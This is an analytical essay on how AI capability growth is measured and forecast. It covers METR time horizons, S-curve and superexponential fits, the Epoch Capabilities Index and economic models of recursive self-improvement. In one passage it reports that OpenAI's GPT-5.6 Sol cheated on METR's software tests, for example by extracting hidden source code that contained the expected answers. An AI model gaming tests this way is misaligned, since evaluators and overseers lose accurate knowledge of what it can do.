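An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. It isn't how long the system can work unattended. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve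 to its successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the system should complete half of the 10-hour tasks, 80% of the one-hour tasks and 20% of the 100-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour.

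Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against the release dates of the leading systems and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### One change of pace or steady acceleration

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The estimated doubling time depended heavily on the start date used for the trend line.

| Systems released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
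|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

This pattern could come from a doubling time that keeps shrinking, as superexponential growth requires, or from a single change of pace. The three periods overlap, and each later start leaves out more of the slow early years, so the fitted doubling time would fall each time even if the pace had changed only once. For example, if the horizon had doubled every 270 days until the start of 2024 and every 90 days after that, evenly spaced measurements up to the end of 2025 would give fitted doubling times of 193 days since 2019, 109 since 2023 and 90 since 2024. The 109-day figure is lower than METR's 131 days but still inside its confidence interval of 107 to 161.

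Noise could account for part of the pattern. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 excludes 196 days, which suggests a real change, but the interval on the older set of tasks was 129 to 211 days, which includes 196. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which was 109 days on the older tasks. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the line became steeper without any change in the systems.

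The online post *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the record as a single change of pace and expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, would by then take up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Developers can't multiply a large budget item by ten as easily as a small one. If the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning caused the faster growth since 2024, the speedup is temporary and has nothing to do with AI improving itself.

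### Too few long tasks

Later measurements have not settled the matter because AI systems improved faster than METR could write hard tasks for them. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. It later calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time.

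If every task took half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. But if METR overestimates only the long tasks, recent systems look too good and growth seems to accelerate when it hasn't. This is quite likely, since the estimates are noisy and tasks often rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated them.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which made growth look slightly slower. But a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, and the horizon had doubled about six times since GPT-4o in May 2024.

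Ordinary modelling choices can have larger effects. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. When an analyst at METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. Without those few failures on easy tasks, the logistic curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the horizon to about 7 hours.

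Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and concludes that the recent acceleration may be only a statistical artifact. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks in the suite were that long.

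In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that its horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. Those two figures are four and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year of growth even at the 89-day doubling time, so the measurement can't show whether growth was speeding up.

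### A fit that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, or midpoint, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

The data did show the slowdown that Ge and colleagues found. On the older set of tasks, the best horizon rose from 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 173 minutes for its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a doubling time of about eight months. But their method also made finding a ceiling more likely. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts equally for every system. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, so a twofold error for GPT-4, with a horizon of about five minutes, counts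 less than a 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their curve therefore depends mostly on the last few systems and very little on the six years of growth before them.

Later systems provide a test of the fitted curve. The best horizons around June 2025, its midpoint, were about 100 minutes, so its ceiling must be near 200 minutes, which is less than four hours. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, and its corrected estimate for that system is about 12 hours. Even the lower end of the confidence interval, five hours, is above the ceiling.

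Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. In this model, basic capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, until July 2026 and then levels off, unless a new breakthrough adds a third curve.

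A horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025 that doubles every seven months would reach about six and a half hours in July 2026. The Decoder reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, so both forecasts were probably too low, and the plain S-curve from Ge and colleagues did worse than the exponential it was meant to challenge. A plateau could still come later. Ge and colleagues say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are.

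### Four shapes, one record

A LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyses the January data with a method from educational testing. The method assigns each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, but it also includes a random component, because two tasks that each take an hour may not be equally hard.

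The analyst then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Because ability is on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially. All four shapes would predict data left out of the fit about equally well.

| Ability over time | Growth of the horizon | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
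| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | Faster than exponential, as fitted | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never | |

The gap between the dates on the two curves widens as the threshold rises, from 10 months at the one-month threshold to 31 months at the 125-year threshold. The second threshold is 1,500 times the first, or about 10.6 doublings. The straight line has a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, so these doublings take nearly four years. They take 25 months on the quadratic curve because its doubling time keeps shrinking.

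The analyst also used a Bayesian model to fit a curve with a finite-time singularity. Such a model starts with a prior, the range of dates the modeller considers plausible before seeing the data, and narrows it as far as the data allow. METR's data hardly changed this range, so someone who already expected a singularity would still expect it around the same date, whether that was 2030 or 2100.

A commenter familiar with METR's data pointed out that it goes back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The analyst added the older systems and again found little difference between the shapes, although all of them fitted poorly around a visible kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Nobody tested two straight lines joined at the kink, even though the analyst thought such a curve fitted METR's original chart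 better by eye. That test would be the most relevant to whether growth keeps accelerating or changed pace once.

### An infinite time horizon

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. It argues that people can complete projects of any length given enough time. An AI that can do any intellectual task a person can would therefore succeed at least 50% of the time on tasks of any length, making its time horizon infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives, the doubling time must shrink at some point before then.

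Replying for METR in a January 2026 note, one of its original study's main authors accepted this as a good argument for eventual superexponential growth, but objected that there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be. In AI Futures' model, one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI able to take over programming work, from 2028 to 2050.

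A simplified calculation shows why the dates vary so much. Suppose the horizon is four hours and the next doubling takes four months. After about 16 doublings, the horizon would reach 125 working years, a threshold that the LessWrong post associates with AI Futures' Automated Coder. The scenarios in the table differ only in how long each doubling takes compared with the one before.

| Each doubling takes | Time to a 125-year horizon | Infinite after |
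|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as long as the last | 12 years | Never |
| 1.05 times as long | 7.9 years | Never |
| The same time | 5.3 years | Never |
| 0.95 times as long | 3.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.9 times as long | 2.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 times as long | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

Existing measurements are too imprecise to show whether each doubling takes 0.95 times as long as the one before or just as long. If the first doubling took 4 months, the sixth would take 3.1 months at a ratio of 0.95 and 4 months at a ratio of 1. METR recorded about six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), but its confidence intervals have typically extended a factor of two in each direction, so its estimate of one system's time horizon can easily be wrong by a whole doubling.

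The argument about infinity also can't show when human-level AI will arrive, because it assumes that such AI will arrive. If the argument is right, the horizon must bend upward at some point before then, but that could be years before or in the last month. The infinity comes from the choice of measure, as in Ord's example of the machine that stops failing. An AI that matches people on long projects would have an infinite horizon but be no more capable than the people it matches.

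METR's note gives a simpler reason to doubt long horizons. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a person's job for three years with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it can do so with no feedback. The extrapolation reaches 125 years, but METR has no tasks that would distinguish these cases, so it is unclear what a 125-year task is.

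### Work without automatic scoring

The horizon of a few hours applies only to certain kinds of work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. A computer can check the answers to METR's tasks, mistakes seldom carry a penalty, and the tasks don't involve other agents. METR found that the horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If a shorter horizon grew at the same rate, the shape of growth would be the same.

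OpenAI has since published figures from its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents' estimated success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. By this measure, the 50% horizon was still only about two hours in October, although Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks months earlier.

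How fast the time horizon grows depends on the success rate chosen. Logistic curves through OpenAI's two figures for each month give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months, which is close to METR's. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% figures are rough, because they are extrapolated well below the shortest tasks OpenAI reported.

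In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam relies on the 80% horizon. He finds that at OpenAI it grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, and concludes that the charts mislead about future growth as well as present capability. He is right about present capability, but his conclusion about growth is weaker, since agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks within seven months. Reliability seems to lag, and a rising 50% horizon may be of little use for a job that needs an 80% success rate.

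METR addressed part of this criticism in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as improving fast and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

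Results were less clear on tasks that require judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But the newest systems' designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two verbal grades show progress but are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

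A single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids this problem by combining the results of many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weaker systems, and hard ones distinguish between stronger systems. Results from systems tested on both kinds link the two, so the index can place GPT-4 and a system released three years later on the same scale.

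Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. These similar rates support the view that the pace changed once, in 2024, and has been roughly steady since. The 2024 speedup also makes it less likely that the kink in METR's record is only noise, though the two measures aren't independent, since both rely heavily on problems with checkable answers.

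Astra's score is a third higher than GPT-4's 125.8, but that doesn't make Astra a third more capable, because the index's zero is set by convention, as it is for degrees Celsius. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the order and the gaps would stay the same, but Astra's lead would shrink from 33% to 18%. A straight line on the index also doesn't show that capability grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, because equal gains in points may represent equal multiples, as they do for Elo ratings in chess.

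The number of index points per doubling of METR's horizon also changes. Lee gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. On the index, o1 scored 142.3. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points from GPT-4 to o1, and about 3.5 from o1 to GPT-5. If the points per doubling kept falling while the index rose in a straight line, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially.

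Systems that companies haven't released may show a different trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on access to the company's internal information. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi accepts that public systems alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the internal systems rule that out.

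If so, the steady rise since 2024 has already ended. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. They would also need to know whether the earlier period includes unreleased systems. If unreleased systems are five points ahead of public ones, including them only at the end of a year makes a 15-point gain look like 20 points.

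### Why benchmark scores jump

Individual benchmarks often show the flat start and sudden climb that people associate with a singularity. In 2026, scores followed this pattern on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules by experimenting. People can solve all of the puzzles. The scores below come from the foundation's own tests, and the odds are approximate because they treat each score as a chance of success.

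| Date in 2026 | Best system | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

In March the best system had almost no success on the test, and less than six months later another system solved most of it. The odds of success roughly tripled every month throughout, rising 86-fold in the four months to July and 3.9-fold in the next six weeks. Progress seems to have accelerated sharply when measured in percentage points, because the score rose by 30 points in the first period and by 32 in the second, which was about a third as long.

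Because the score is bounded, it follows a logistic curve when the odds grow at a steady rate, and that curve is flat near both 0% and 100%. If the odds start at one in a thousand and triple every month, the score starts at 0.1% and reaches 0.9% after two months, 7.5% after four, 42% after six and 87% after eight. Someone who looked only at the first few months would think AI couldn't do the test. Three scores from two companies' systems can't show that ability on ARC-AGI-3 rose steadily, but they give no reason to think that it sped up.

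Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a version that had memory features OpenAI designed. Only the standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison, so comparing 0.5% in March with 99.9% in September would count the change of harness as growth.

Scores jump more sharply on tasks with many steps. If a task has 100 steps and one error ruins it, a system that gets 95% of steps right completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%, so a gain of less than five percentage points per step moves the score across most of its range. Ge and colleagues cite research showing that even diminishing gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a system completes.

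According to METR's note, most benchmark designers, including METR, write tasks that current systems can't do but may manage in one or two years. Scores on a new benchmark therefore start near zero. If the designers judge the difficulty well, scores will rise sharply within a couple of years, even if the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed.

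## Whether research feeds back strongly enough

Several curves fit the record of AI capability, so we can't tell from the record whether capability feeds back into its own improvement. We can test the third premise by looking at research itself. Better AI can do more research, but further improvements may take more research to find. Growth speeds up only if the supply of research rises faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

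### Two brakes on new ideas

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Ord writes as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ and β represent two effects that slow progress. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. Later ideas are also harder to find, and β measures how quickly the difficulty rises. Kremer's population model omits both effects by setting λ to 1 and β to 0.

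Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^λA^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is 0.4, the growth rate falls by 24% each time technology doubles. So a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed past steady growth to a rising population, which supplied more and more researchers.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Ord then supposes that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. A now measures how efficiently the software uses that power. When efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

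$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

The feedback exponent r is therefore 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table uses a λ of 0.5 and a first doubling time of six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the recent pace for AI software.

| β | r | Each doubling takes | All doublings together take | Time to a thousandfold gain |
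|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.93 times as long as the last | About 15 times the first, or 7.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | The same time | For ever | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.07 times as long | For ever | 7 years |

A difference of 0.2 in β determines whether the formula reaches infinity, but it changes the time needed for a thousandfold gain by less than a factor of two. Even a feedback loop that is slowing down could therefore change a great deal before it faded.

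Ord points out that this models a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Some authors, including Forethought, instead use r for the ratio λ/β, the return to research. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the threshold is the same, but the numbers differ. The return is 1.25 in the table's first row and 0.83 in its last.

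The return shows whether growth speeds up, but not by how much. In one of Forethought's examples, the return is 3 and each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, assuming researchers never duplicate work. If duplication lowered λ to 0.5 and the return stayed the same, each doubling would take 79% as long as the last.

### The return on past research

Under Jones's equation, technology grows steadily when the rising number of researchers exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research. The return to research then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. From a record of steady growth, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not each value separately, and the same limit applies to Moore's law and Wright's law.

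In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research effort in several industries. By the mid-2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

For chips, this result points towards an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as evidence against one. Over those four decades or so, research effort doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, which gives a return of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. For the American economy as a whole, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a return of only about a third. A feedback loop that had to improve technology in general would therefore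 slow down, but one that improved chip design might speed up if factories could keep pace with the designers.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, compares progress in five software fields with the research effort behind it. The table gives the paper's 90% intervals beside the central estimates that Forethought reports.

| Field | Return to research | 90% interval |
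|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of experience needed) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and SAT solving is among the fields least like modern AI. The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, where the central estimate is below 1. Even there, Erdil and colleagues call the evidence that research effort drove progress weak, because they couldn't correct for the possibility that rapid improvement may have attracted more contributors.

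Forethought's own estimate for AI software is higher, at about 1 to 4. Forethought starts from figures like the one for computer vision, then multiplies them by up to two for improvements made after a system's main training, and by up to two again for abilities that earlier systems lacked. Adjusting upwards is reasonable in both cases, since measures of efficiency miss these gains. But the size of the adjustments is a judgement, and without them the range would be much closer to 1.

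Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a fuller model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that full automation would at first make progress 2 to 32 times faster, and gave a 60% chance that progress would then accelerate further. Their model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance for ten years. This result doesn't independently confirm Forethought's estimate, because they drew heavily on the same earlier research.

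The return must also fall eventually, because there is a limit to what software can do on a given machine. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, since humans are probably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. If that's right, the return could stay above 1 long after AI takes over research, but nobody can measure the return in advance.

### Experiments need computing power

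All these estimates compare progress with the number of researchers, but researchers also got more computing power every year. If experiments produced much of the progress, AI researchers on a fixed set of machines would achieve less than the record suggests.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect evidence that experiments matter a great deal. They cite one estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power for experiments rather than final training runs, and another that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI systems.

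Suppose research effort is a weighted mix of labour and experimental computing power, E:

$$\text{effort} = (CA)^{1-s} E^{s}$$

The weight s is the share of progress that depends on experiments. If E is fixed, the feedback exponent becomes 1 + (1 − s)λ − β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, growth no longer accelerates once s reaches 20%. The salary estimate implies that s is roughly two-thirds if computing accounts for the rest. In that case, the return to research has to be above 3 for growth to accelerate.

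This formula still lets extra researchers make up for scarce computing power to some degree. If they couldn't, progress would stop speeding up once the existing researchers kept every machine busy. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well one can replace the other was inconclusive.

Forethought's best reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many experiments, so E in the formula becomes EA and the exponent returns to 1 + λ − β. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If they have to test each idea on a system that needs as much compute as the latest one, they will use up the compute they saved on bigger experiments.

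Small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch design flaws before starting a run, stop runs once the results were clear, or work on prompts and surrounding software, which need little computing. But past researchers kept gaining access to larger machines, and each increase in scale may have made new ideas easy to find. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

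That pattern might reflect what researchers were looking for. Computing power was growing quickly, so they had good reason to seek methods that worked on large machines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI improving itself on fixed hardware might look for, and find, different methods.

After weighing the computing objection, Forethought lowered its estimate of the return on research from 1–4 to 0.5–2, so growth could either speed up or slow down. Long training runs also add delay unless each run is shorter than the last, because a new generation of AI can't be finished before its training run ends.

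More historical data is unlikely to narrow that range much. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing claims rest on weak data and poorly specified models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a good experiment, in which a company would give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but they suggest that companies could at least ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

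### What AI adds to research so far

AI doesn't yet do all the research, but companies have begun to report how much it helps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change from chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company's coding agent appeared, and output per person has risen eightfold.

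That eightfold rise is in lines of code, and writing code is only one part of research. If programming took up half of researchers' time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only 1.8 times as fast. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, which is close to this figure, though more computing power could also explain the speedup.

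Anthropic also has some evidence on judgement, which is harder to automate than programming. It compared the decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. In September, the programmer Simon Willison reproduced a chart from the company showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steepest rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But spending is an input to research, and it may rise much faster than research output.

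Cunningham and colleagues use such reports to test whether the loop can sustain acceleration without more staff or computing power. They estimate from past systems that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, takes about 15% more software efficiency. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. The loop therefore sustains acceleration only if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

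Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, their productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

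Both numbers are uncertain. One of the estimates they list has software efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, below the 9% they observed. But the observed figure is probably too high. It comes from people rating their own productivity, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. It also describes the researchers' own work, and if labour is a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point. These problems with the observed figure make their conclusion more likely to be right than the first comparison suggests.

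The average could still hide a recent change. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would be 9% a point, but each of the last four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls the calculation "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Fast progress alone would not show that the loop had passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics. When the number is above 1, improvements amplify each other from one development cycle to the next. This amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up. Companies can also make rapid progress without it, for example by buying more computing power.

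### Easy improvements first

AI might also speed up research for a while and then run out of suitable problems. Suppose training a system consists of two processes that cost the same. If AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary speedup a growth spurt, during which measurements could briefly exceed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

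METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, contestants had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, much of it spent on ideas that failed, and cost about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to improve an already fast version.

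The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people continued to make progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. In Jones's equation, the agents had a high δ, but difficulty rose steeply for them. This is one narrow task, and a better model might find improvements that these agents could not. If each new model did, the bursts of progress could come close enough together to look like steady acceleration.

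### Signs in the wider economy

Nordhaus looked for the feedback in economic statistics instead. His 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* examines whether computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour, easily enough for growth to keep accelerating. If they can't, the scarce inputs limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

If the feedback is strong enough, it should be visible in spending. Suppose computing becomes 20% cheaper each year relative to labour. If a 1% fall in its relative price leads firms to use 1.5% more computing per worker, their spending on computing rises by about 12% a year relative to wages. If they use only 0.5% more, that relative spending falls by about 11% a year, even though they are using more computing. Nordhaus therefore checked whether capital's share of income was rising, and also whether productivity growth was accelerating.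 Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

A 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that the productivity test would still fail. About 90% of the more than 5,000 executives surveyed said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than 0.5% a year.

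Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting a transformed economy than at predicting one early, because a small sector can grow quickly for years before it noticeably changes economy-wide totals. AI research might also accelerate while the rest of the economy does not. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics.

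Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money to spend on the chips and data that make the next system more capable. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their 15% threshold, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. A company's AI could therefore keep accelerating even if the software loop alone were too weak, as long as customers and investors kept paying for more machines.
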